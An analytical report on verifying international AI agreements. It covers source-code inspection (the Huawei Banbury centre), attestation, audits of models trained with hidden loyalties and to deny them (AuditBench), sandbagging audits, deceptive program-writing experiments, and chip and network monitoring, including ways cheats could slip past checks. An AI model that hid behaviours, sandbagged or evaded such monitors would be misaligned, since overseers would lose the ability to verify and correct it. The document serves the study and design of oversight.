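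Testing a program is a poor substitute for reading its complete code. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an inspector only sees how a program responds to certain test inputs, its owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs undetected. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't tell them from the real occasion, and a discovery that gives the program power over everyone else would be hard to fake convincingly.

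Even complete code may be too hard to analyse. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program whose author is trying to deceive the reader. In 2013, members of the LessWrong forum held a tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their bounded programs would do rather than running them, because the proof searches would take far too long. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. Trained AI models are even less like the short programs in these theorems.

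Finally, disclosure has to be safe. The parties exchange code before either has won, and the code may contain the methods that lead to the discovery or reveal weaknesses that a rival could attack. A party that expects to lose its lead by sharing its code will not share it, however good the proofs are.

Programs may sometimes need only a partial view of each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the first table. Each program was told only how likely it was to be facing each of eight known programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that these probabilities removed. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how likely it had to be that the opponent was one the program would cooperate with.

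When the programs required a probability of 50%, full cooperation became stable at a transparency of 0.14 if the signals reflected behaviour, and at 0.07 if they reflected the programs' text. With behavioural signals and a required probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread. Every population at or above the transparency threshold ended up cooperating fully.

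These results are encouraging when the stakes are modest. But when the programs required certainty, they needed complete transparency. A party that could lose everything by misjudging one rival would have to require near-certainty. It would also face programs that do not come from a known list of eight.

### Language models as readers and players

Language models can avoid the difficulty of formal proof by reading an ordinary program and judging what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled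 every name in the code. The models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness.

Newer models would probably do better, but these programs came from a research library and weren't written to mislead an inspector. An error rate of 12% would also be far too high for a treaty in which a party could lose everything because of a single mistaken judgement.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and at every stage the models could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive models exploited the cooperative ones moderately but did not do substantially better than their opponents overall.

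The researchers then calculated which types would spread if more successful types were copied more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, including coins that belong to the other player, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both. After the first stage, the programs inspected each other's code much less, while the models adapted to what their opponents had done before. Programs could retaliate in these games because each played many moves, an option that the loser of a discovery lottery does not have.

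*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of the other player's code, each model saw a score from 0% to 100% for how similar that player was to it, and gave ten answers for each setting. Without a score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, and the older GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Six models defected at a score of 0% and cooperated every time at 100%, with the switch complete somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the score was 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated when the score was 100%.

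This resembles Tennenholtz's exact-copy program with a looser standard of similarity. But the experiment did not guarantee that the score was true. Three of the models cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable, and in further tests Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. A cheat could exploit such a model with a false score, whereas FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof.

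Glass's tournament most closely resembles the discovery lottery. Nine short documents in plain English each described when their side would share a prize. For every pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided whether the side that held the prize would share it. Under the highest-scoring document, a side shared if and only if the other side would have shared with it. When two such documents are paired, each side's decision depends on the other's, as with two FairBots. The model resolved this circularity in favour of sharing, but it relied on judgement rather than proof.

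The document that always takes came last, because only the one that always shares gave it anything. The one that always shares came second to last, because four of the nine took from it. With a prize of 60, a side loses about five times as much by not receiving a share as by giving one, so it helps to write a document that nobody can misread.

The ranking therefore agrees with the theory, but the tournament left out the hardest part of the problem. Claude applied each document as its author submitted it, so no winner could change the text after seeing the prize.

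## What inspecting real AI code can and cannot establish

Inspectors at a real AI laboratory could rely on far fewer assumptions than Glass's tournament did. They would have to find out whether the disclosed code is complete, whether the laboratory runs it, what it will do, and whether it will stay unchanged after they leave. They would need good answers to all four, because even a perfect analysis of a program is useless if the laboratory runs a different one.

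Telephone networks offer some practical experience of checking that code is complete and that the reviewed code is the code in use.

### Inspecting Huawei's code in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the equipment that Huawei sold to British phone companies, down to the source code, and reported the weaknesses they found. Although HCSEC did not enforce a treaty, it is probably the closest real precedent for verifying one by source-code inspection, because Huawei let people vetted by a wary foreign state read its source code for years.

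The inspectors were Huawei employees. In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned their independence and recommended replacing them with staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Security Adviser decided against this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The inspectors needed to see all the code and talk to the engineers, and Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for outsiders. The government relied on other safeguards instead. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an Oversight Board chaired by a GCHQ executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy, supervised the laboratory. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year that the laboratory could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

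The laboratory was small, with 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 product evaluations completed that year (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). It aimed to examine every relevant product at least every two years. Huawei had 30 days to deliver requested source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware.

Inspectors also need to be free to choose what they inspect. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had limited the government's freedom to decide which products the laboratory analysed, and insisted that no contract or negotiation should limit it.

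The worst surprise was that the inspectors had not received all the code. In 2011 they first tried, and failed, to show that the software in British networks was built from the code they had received. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2018) reported that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the laboratory had worked with incomplete code for more than six years. The Board gave an administrative explanation and did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but an inspector who receives only the remaining files cannot tell whether an omission was accidental or deliberate.

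### From source code to running software

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a compiler usually translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. The phone network runs this binary, not the source that the inspectors read. To check whether the binary came from that source, inspectors can compile the source themselves and compare the result with the binary in use.

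Inspectors can use a cryptographic hash to check easily whether a machine holds the same version of the code they reviewed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a whole file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Inspectors can therefore record the hash of the version they reviewed and later compare it with the hash of the version on the machine.

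This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary compilation often isn't reproducible because, for example, the compiler may insert the date or its output may depend on the machine's settings. HCSEC accepted a looser standard, "binary equivalence", under which the two files could differ as long as the inspectors could explain the differences.

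A successful match is also strong evidence that the code is complete, because a build with missing files usually fails or produces something different. But this evidence covers only that one product, and the owner could still have another somewhere else.

Huawei and the inspectors tried the method on four products. By early 2018, after much work on all sides, they could build one of them repeatably. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on other software versions that the British networks did not have. The Board blamed Huawei's build process. The machines that compiled the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The Board wrote that it could not be confident that the source code HCSEC had examined was precisely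 the code used to build the software in British networks.

By the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the inspectors had matched eight product builds. Each match was still a special project rather than a routine result of how Huawei made its software. Britain's four operators were running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse the same product several times.

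Huawei's build process was unusually messy, and a developer that prepared for inspection from the start could do much better. But these difficulties arose even though Huawei wanted to keep its customers and was broadly cooperating. A state that wanted to cheat could create the same confusion on purpose and blame it on bad engineering.

The Board also stressed that a match between source and binary does not show whether the software is secure. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of a common security library, in four different versions. Other lines of code replaced safe functions with unsafe ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led this work, did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. The 2013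 review had found only that the vulnerabilities up to then "could be explained" as genuine mistakes. Inspectors can seldom say more than that, because a careless error and a deliberate back door may consist of identical code.

### Letting the chip report what it runs

At an AI company, the inspectors would have to confirm that the files they reviewed are the ones running on thousands of chips in somebody else's building. Attestation lets them do this remotely. When a machine starts, a chip calculates the hash of the software it loads and signs that hash with a secret key the manufacturer built in. The inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with the one they recorded. Two related features are already common. Secure boot prevents a machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature, and confidential computing shields a running program and its data from the machine's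 operator.

Attestation requires inspectors to trust the chip and everyone who helped make it, instead of the operator. This is a problem between rival states. If an American company designs the chips and holds the keys, China has little reason to believe a signed report about an American data centre.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways around this. They propose that chipmakers adopt open designs for the security features, which experts from every side could examine. Inspectors would also scan the layout of finished chips and compare it with the published design, much as HCSEC compared binaries with source code. Both steps still need research, and existing chips that are not secure enough might need replacing. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, partly by combining these features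 with forms of continuous monitoring. But they expect a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research has progressed substantially.

Model weights pose a further problem because they come from training, not a compiler. The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training with the declared code and data and check whether the weights match. That would cost about as much as the original training, and small differences in how machines do arithmetic can change the result. Baker and colleagues therefore consider repeating only parts of the training. If inspectors repeat ten randomly chosen segments out of a hundred, they have only a 10% chance of catching tampering confined to one segment. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to pass such a check is an unsolved problem.

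Even a perfect repetition of the training run would only confirm where the weights came from, and inspectors would still have to work out how the model will behave.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

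The proof for treaty compliance starts by assuming that someone has built a perfect checker, which reads any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever break the treaty. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own source code, breaks the treaty if the answer is that it will comply, and complies otherwise. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

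The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program, so some software can still be verified. A useful checker can sometimes return "I can't tell", and a treaty can treat that answer as a failure. The inspected party then has to submit a program that the checker can handle. It might use a restricted programming language in which every loop has a fixed limit, or attach a formal proof that the program follows the rules. Checking such a proof is mechanical, even if finding it took years. FairBot already applies this rule to its opponents, defecting against any program whose cooperation it cannot prove.

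Researchers can prove that real software meets its specification. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of this for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, and its developers designed it with the proof in mind.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Inspectors could in principle check every possible state of a real computer, but in practice there are too many. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

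A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. Nobody has an exact statement of "this system will not use its lead to dominate the others". A small program that controls access to a data centre is therefore a much better candidate for proof than an AI that runs there.

### Why a trained model's code reveals so little

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies the input by the weights in a certain order. Each step always finishes, so the main obstacle to inspection is the weights rather than Rice's theorem. The same program behaves quite differently when someone loads different weights.

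For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, to make 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when they discussed policy. Others always flattered the user, or tried to make the user emotionally attached. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. All 56 share the same architecture, so inspectors who read only the code that runs them could not tell which versions favour Russia and which flatter the user.

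The inspectors therefore have to study the model itself. Black-box methods examine only its answers, while white-box methods need its weights. Many white-box methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer, and look for patterns in them. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activations in ordinary language. A probe is a simple statistical test for one thing, such as whether the model is being deceptive.

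*AuditBench* measures how much these methods help. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every model and set-up.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
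|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts (the best tool) | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty (the worst tool) | 22.3% |
| Average over all tools, on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tools were black-box ones. White-box tools helped with some models and made things slightly worse with others, but in a few cases they were decisive. In one group, a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. At other times the investigator had the evidence and missed its meaning. One model secretly faked solutions to programming problems, and the autoencoder picked out features about the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about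 puzzles and code.

These figures are probably too pessimistic in one respect, since the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model and a more capable one might do better. The test was easy in other respects. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model was hiding something, so the results don't measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that the behaviours they implanted by brief training are easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

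With Yudkowsky's payoffs of 1,000 for domination and 10 for sharing, this falls far short of what a treaty would need. If the other parties missed 42% of attempts to cheat and stopped the rest, the loss from a failed attempt would have to be about 700 to deter cheating. At the detection rate for the hardest models, it would have to be about 3,500. Repeating the audit would help only a little if the same methods kept missing the same behaviours.

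*AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with back doors and secret loyalties in AI models, argues that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic back doors. It recommends adding white-box tests and access to the training data. *AuditBench* is less encouraging about white-box tests, at least with the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried. But both works agree that inspectors who can only question a model will miss a great deal.

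### Models that hide what they can do

A treaty might also limit what AI systems can do, and a party could evade such a limit with a model that deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this with two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged in some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify which models sandbagged.

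After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged one model out of five correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly accused the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, one team and five models are too few to calculate a reliable error rate. The false accusations are still worrying, because a government that has been wrongly accused three times can easily dismiss a fourth accusation that is true.

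The auditors had much more success when they trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the models' full abilities every time. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it did not reliably show which ones were. But inspectors who only want to know how capable a model is can train every model a little before testing it and use the higher score.

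Limits on capability may therefore be easier to verify than a ban on hidden loyalties, provided the inspected party lets inspectors train its models. However, the first team made its models sandbag artificially, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to hide its abilities might be harder to unlock.

### After the inspectors leave

A hash reveals any change to a file, but not whether the change is harmful. An urgent security repair and a new hidden loyalty both produce a different hash. Unless the parties forbid all changes, including repairs, they have to inspect every new version.

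Huawei's case shows why inspectors need to check even small updates. In 2019 the UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre found critical vulnerabilities in some of Huawei's equipment for fixed lines. Huawei repaired them on time, but the repair added a command that switched off other protective checks. The centre's Oversight Board attributed this to poor engineering. Inspectors who looked only at the original product would have missed the added command.

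A small amount of extra training can greatly change a trained model's behaviour, as the 56 versions of Llama show. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers run automatic tests on every version they save during training. These tests are easy to repeat, but they share the weaknesses of the audits described above. Thorough audits take longer, and *AI Integrity* notes that they are expensive for the largest models.

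An AI that rewrites itself is even harder to keep track of. Suppose a treaty allows an AI to replace itself only with a successor that it can prove will comply. The successor will make its own decisions by proving things from the same axioms. To approve it without foreseeing each decision, the first AI would have to prove, for every statement P, that if those axioms prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every P, including the false ones, so its proofs would be worthless. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. The AI could approve a successor that relies on weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

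It may be more practical for inspectors, rather than the AI, to decide which successors can run. Secure boot could restrict the chips to versions signed by both parties' inspectors. Judging each successor would still be as difficult as judging any trained model, but no version could start on those chips without the inspectors' knowledge. The owner could still train a different model on other chips, and examining the inspected code would not reveal it.

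These arrangements also depend on the owner not tampering with the hardware, which may sit in the owner's building for years. Anti-tamper techniques make tampering harder or at least visible. Seals show that someone has opened a case. Some devices erase their secret keys when a sensor detects an intrusion, and can then no longer sign reports. Baker and colleagues list protective server enclosures and tamper protection inside chips among the technologies engineers still need to develop. A party that has decided to leave the treaty can break the seals openly. The other parties then know, but the violator still has the machines and the weights.

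### The owner is not a program

Inspecting a government's AI cannot establish how the government will decide to use it. Even if inspectors could prove that a model has no hidden loyalties and faithfully follows its operator's instructions, they would know that it will do what the government wants, but not what the government will want in two years. A government that planned to dominate the others would also want an obedient model, so this proof would not rule out such a plan.

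The inspectors would learn more if the model were built to refuse certain orders from its own government, and if the government could neither retrain nor replace it. The code would then limit what the government could do with that model. Few governments would accept such a limit on a system they consider vital to their security, and one that did could still give the refused orders to people or other machines.

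Britain decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G network because of a supply problem that no inspector could have found in the code. In 2020 new American sanctions cut Huawei off from some of its suppliers, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give sufficient assurance about products that Huawei would have to redesign. That July the government committed to removing the equipment by 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. The Oversight Board published its seventh annual report in 2021, and City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the next had still not appeared nearly two years later.

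## Continuous monitoring of chips, data centres and laboratories

A party that intends to cheat can give inspectors a compliant model to study and train a different one on other chips. Continuous monitoring is meant to address this. Occasional visits would not be enough because a chip, unlike a missile factory, can switch to a forbidden computation and back within seconds.

### The gates at Votkinsk

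The United States and the Soviet Union once monitored each other's missile factories day and night. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both to destroy a whole class of missiles and never possess them again. Compliance was hard to check at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters of similar size and weight, and similar railway wagons. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

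The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gates 24 hours a day for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. They could weigh and measure any wagon big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and X-ray its contents with a machine called CargoScan. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and look at it with the canister open. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. There they checked vehicles carrying missile stages or any cargo above an agreed size.

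Setting up the monitoring took longer than the treaty's timetable suggests. The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect. CargoScan was still not working in June 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings before the Americans could deliver and test it. Lifflander (2015) describes a "missile crisis" at the gates in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready and an intercontinental missile left the plant. He considers it a rare low point. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, according to NTI's *Elimination of Their Intermediate Range and Shorter Range Missiles*.

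Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk could establish that no SS-20 left through them, but it couldn't rule out that another factory was assembling the missiles. Inspectors didn't need to enter the plant because a missile is large and has to leave by road or rail. A trained AI model is a file that can be sent over a network or carried out on a small drive, so inspectors of AI development have to find something else to monitor that is large and hard to move.

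### Why the proposals start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and hide. Compute requires chips, which Harack, Trager and colleagues consider easier to control because they are physical objects (*Verification for International AI Governance*, University of Oxford, 2025). Specialised AI chips also outperform other hardware by so much that a large project can hardly do without them. Such a project needs thousands of these chips, as well as buildings and a great deal of electricity.

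This approach depends on a decisive advance requiring a lot of compute. That is a reasonable assumption for the large training runs behind today's leading models. But the next step over one of Yudkowsky's cliffs might come from an idea that somebody can test on a few machines, and a treaty that only counts chips would not prevent that.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, 2024) starts with an inventory, in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. In March 2026, MIRI judged that states could begin this almost immediately if they gave each other access.

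A more technical option would have the chips report their own location. A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. Each answer is signed with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can make another machine answer from the declared location, and current chips don't protect their keys well enough to stop a state from doing this.

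Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because a secret data centre may be hard to find, while almost all advanced chips pass through the same few suppliers. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several sites train one model together. Sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly complete a training run that none could manage alone, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

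An inventory of chips has to start from a correct total, which is difficult because any chip not declared at the start will be missing from the count. Factories can account for every new chip, but millions of older ones have already been sold and resold. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes searching for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

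### How much training is too much

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need a rule for how the chips may be used. The MIRI draft prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

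How long a forbidden training run takes depends on the number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an NVIDIA H100 achieves in training, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Sixteen would need about five years, but would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days. A treaty with FLOP thresholds therefore also has to limit the size of unmonitored clusters and prevent people from combining many small ones. The draft would move existing chips into monitored facilities.

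Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If they made training three times as efficient every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what initially took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft allows the parties to change the thresholds and prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Counting chips cannot verify a ban on research, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for that.

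### Accounting for every chip-hour

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Compute accounting addresses this much as a financial audit would. The operator records what each chip did, and inspectors check part of the record, for example by repeating some of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

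Under the same assumptions, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 are enough for about 10²³ FLOP. That is ten times the amount for which the MIRI draft requires approval, and a tenth of the amount it prohibits. An operator who used the unexplained hours every month could complete a prohibited run in ten months. Explaining 99% is therefore not enough at a site of this size, and larger sites need an even higher percentage.

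Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips an especially promising supplementary measure. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users, which are usually short texts, but not the large sets of corrections to the model's weights that chips constantly exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. The measure becomes weaker as developers find ways to train with less communication between chips.

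Other ideas would take longer, such as attaching a secure processor to every AI chip to keep records and control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart thought one version might be ready to retrofit in under two years, but warned that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research.

### Six layers

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm four things: that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that the models meet the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that no hidden data centres exist. They proposed six layers of verification, each of which could confirm all four if fully built.

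| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what the chips ran | Rivals distrust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Probably requires separate trusted clusters to analyse the evidence |
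| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each layer misses half of all attempts to cheat. If all six are independent, 1.6% of attempts escape. But the three layers at the bottom of the table all become weaker when a project employs a few very loyal people. If those three always failed together, they would work as a single layer, and 6% of attempts would escape. Yudkowsky's payoffs require a 99% chance of stopping an attempt when failure carries no penalty, and neither case reaches that.

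Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be available first, though nobody knows how effective they would be.

### Assuming the worst

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even in unfavourable conditions. They assumed that distributed training works almost as well as training at a single site, that algorithms improve quickly, so a given number of chips can do much more, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work in detail.

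On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres if they started immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. States would install simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and analyse the evidence in another data centre, built for the purpose and checked by both sides, without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues rated AI-enabled weapons much worse. They expected only limited verification even after five years, because weapons move around and no army wants a rival to inspect them. Their rating for a scheme to detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems rose from "no" to "maybe".

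These ratings are expert judgements about engineering that mostly doesn't exist yet. The same few people wrote much of this literature. Scher worked on the Oxford report and both MIRI documents, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and with Baker. The publications' broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number would suggest.

### Watching the cables

Naci Cankaya's proposal is the closest to the arrangement at Votkinsk because it concentrates on what crosses a cluster's boundary. Cankaya's working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (June 2026) describes the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of the boundary device.

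Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever both trust the same complex chip. According to the draft, arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The proposal avoids this problem by using optical splitters. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two copies, so two computers can receive the same data. It contains no electronics that could secretly change the signal, and experts from both sides can take one apart.

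1. Guards, cameras and sensors seal off the cluster, so that data can enter and leave only through a few monitored fibres.
2. A device on the fibres overwrites parts of the messages that could hide a signal and sends the messages on at fixed times. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so that neither can choose the result.
3. A computer that the inspectors trust calculates hashes of the data passing through. Only these hashes go to the inspectors. A splitter also gives the operator a copy, to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
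4. The operator stores the original data, along with a list of what each part contains.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data into a sealed room on the site. The operator can't substitute a more innocent record, because its hash would be different.
6. In that room, each side's equipment repeats the recorded computation and checks it against the rules. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

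Inspectors may not trust the powerful chips needed to repeat a computation. They can give such a chip the inputs but not the result the operator claims, then compare the chip's output with the claimed result on a much simpler computer of their own. A rigged chip can't fake a match with a result it hasn't received.

The equipment should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps between the chips inside would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5%. Inspectors might need these to monitor training, when chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside. So far the design is better suited to monitoring the use of finished models than to monitoring training.

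The set-up is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues state that it needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect purpose-built hardware to close the gap, because other engineers have built similar filters that run at full speed.

The boundary device also doesn't prevent a forbidden computation inside the cluster, but it makes the results harder to get out. Some hidden communication would remain possible, mainly through small variations in what a model produces. Cankaya and colleagues hope to reduce this by making the computations exactly repeatable, so that any variation would stand out, though they don't expect to eliminate it. A small leak may be acceptable if the forbidden result is a new model, which is a very large file, but the answer to a decisive scientific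 question might fit in a few lines.

### What random checks can establish

The last two steps of Cankaya's design rely on sampling. Suppose a fraction *p* of the recorded computations break the rules, and inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance that they find no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5% for 300 checks, so inspectors who find no violations in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the computations break the rules. More generally, if *n* checks find no violations, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small, and e⁻³ is about 5%.

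| Random checks, all clean | Violations are below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% breach | Chance of catching a 0.1% breach | Chance of catching a 0.01% breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

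The size of the data centre does not affect these figures, which makes the method attractive for very large ones. Cankaya's draft considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Inspectors could limit violations there to 0.03% by checking 10,000 requests.

However, a breach that takes up only 0.01% of the 17 billion daily requests still amounts to 1.7 million requests a day, and 10,000 checks have only a 63% chance of including even one of them. Even if every detection led the other parties to stop the cheat, a 63% chance would deter a party with Yudkowsky's payoffs only if it stood to lose about 570 by failing. If the breach continued, 10,000 new checks every day would almost certainly reveal it within ten days. But a single decisive request has only about one chance in 1.7 million of being checked.

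The 3/*n* rule assumes that the inspectors choose at random, that the operator cannot predict or influence their choice, and that the record is complete and cannot be changed afterwards. A clean result is therefore no evidence about a hidden data centre, or about work inside the cluster that the record leaves out.

Each check must also detect a violation when one is present. If the checks detect only half of the violations they encounter, 300 clean checks give a limit of 2% instead of 1%. No number of checks will detect a kind of violation that always looks innocent. The 95% figure means that if violations were more common than the limit, a clean result like this would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the other party is honest.

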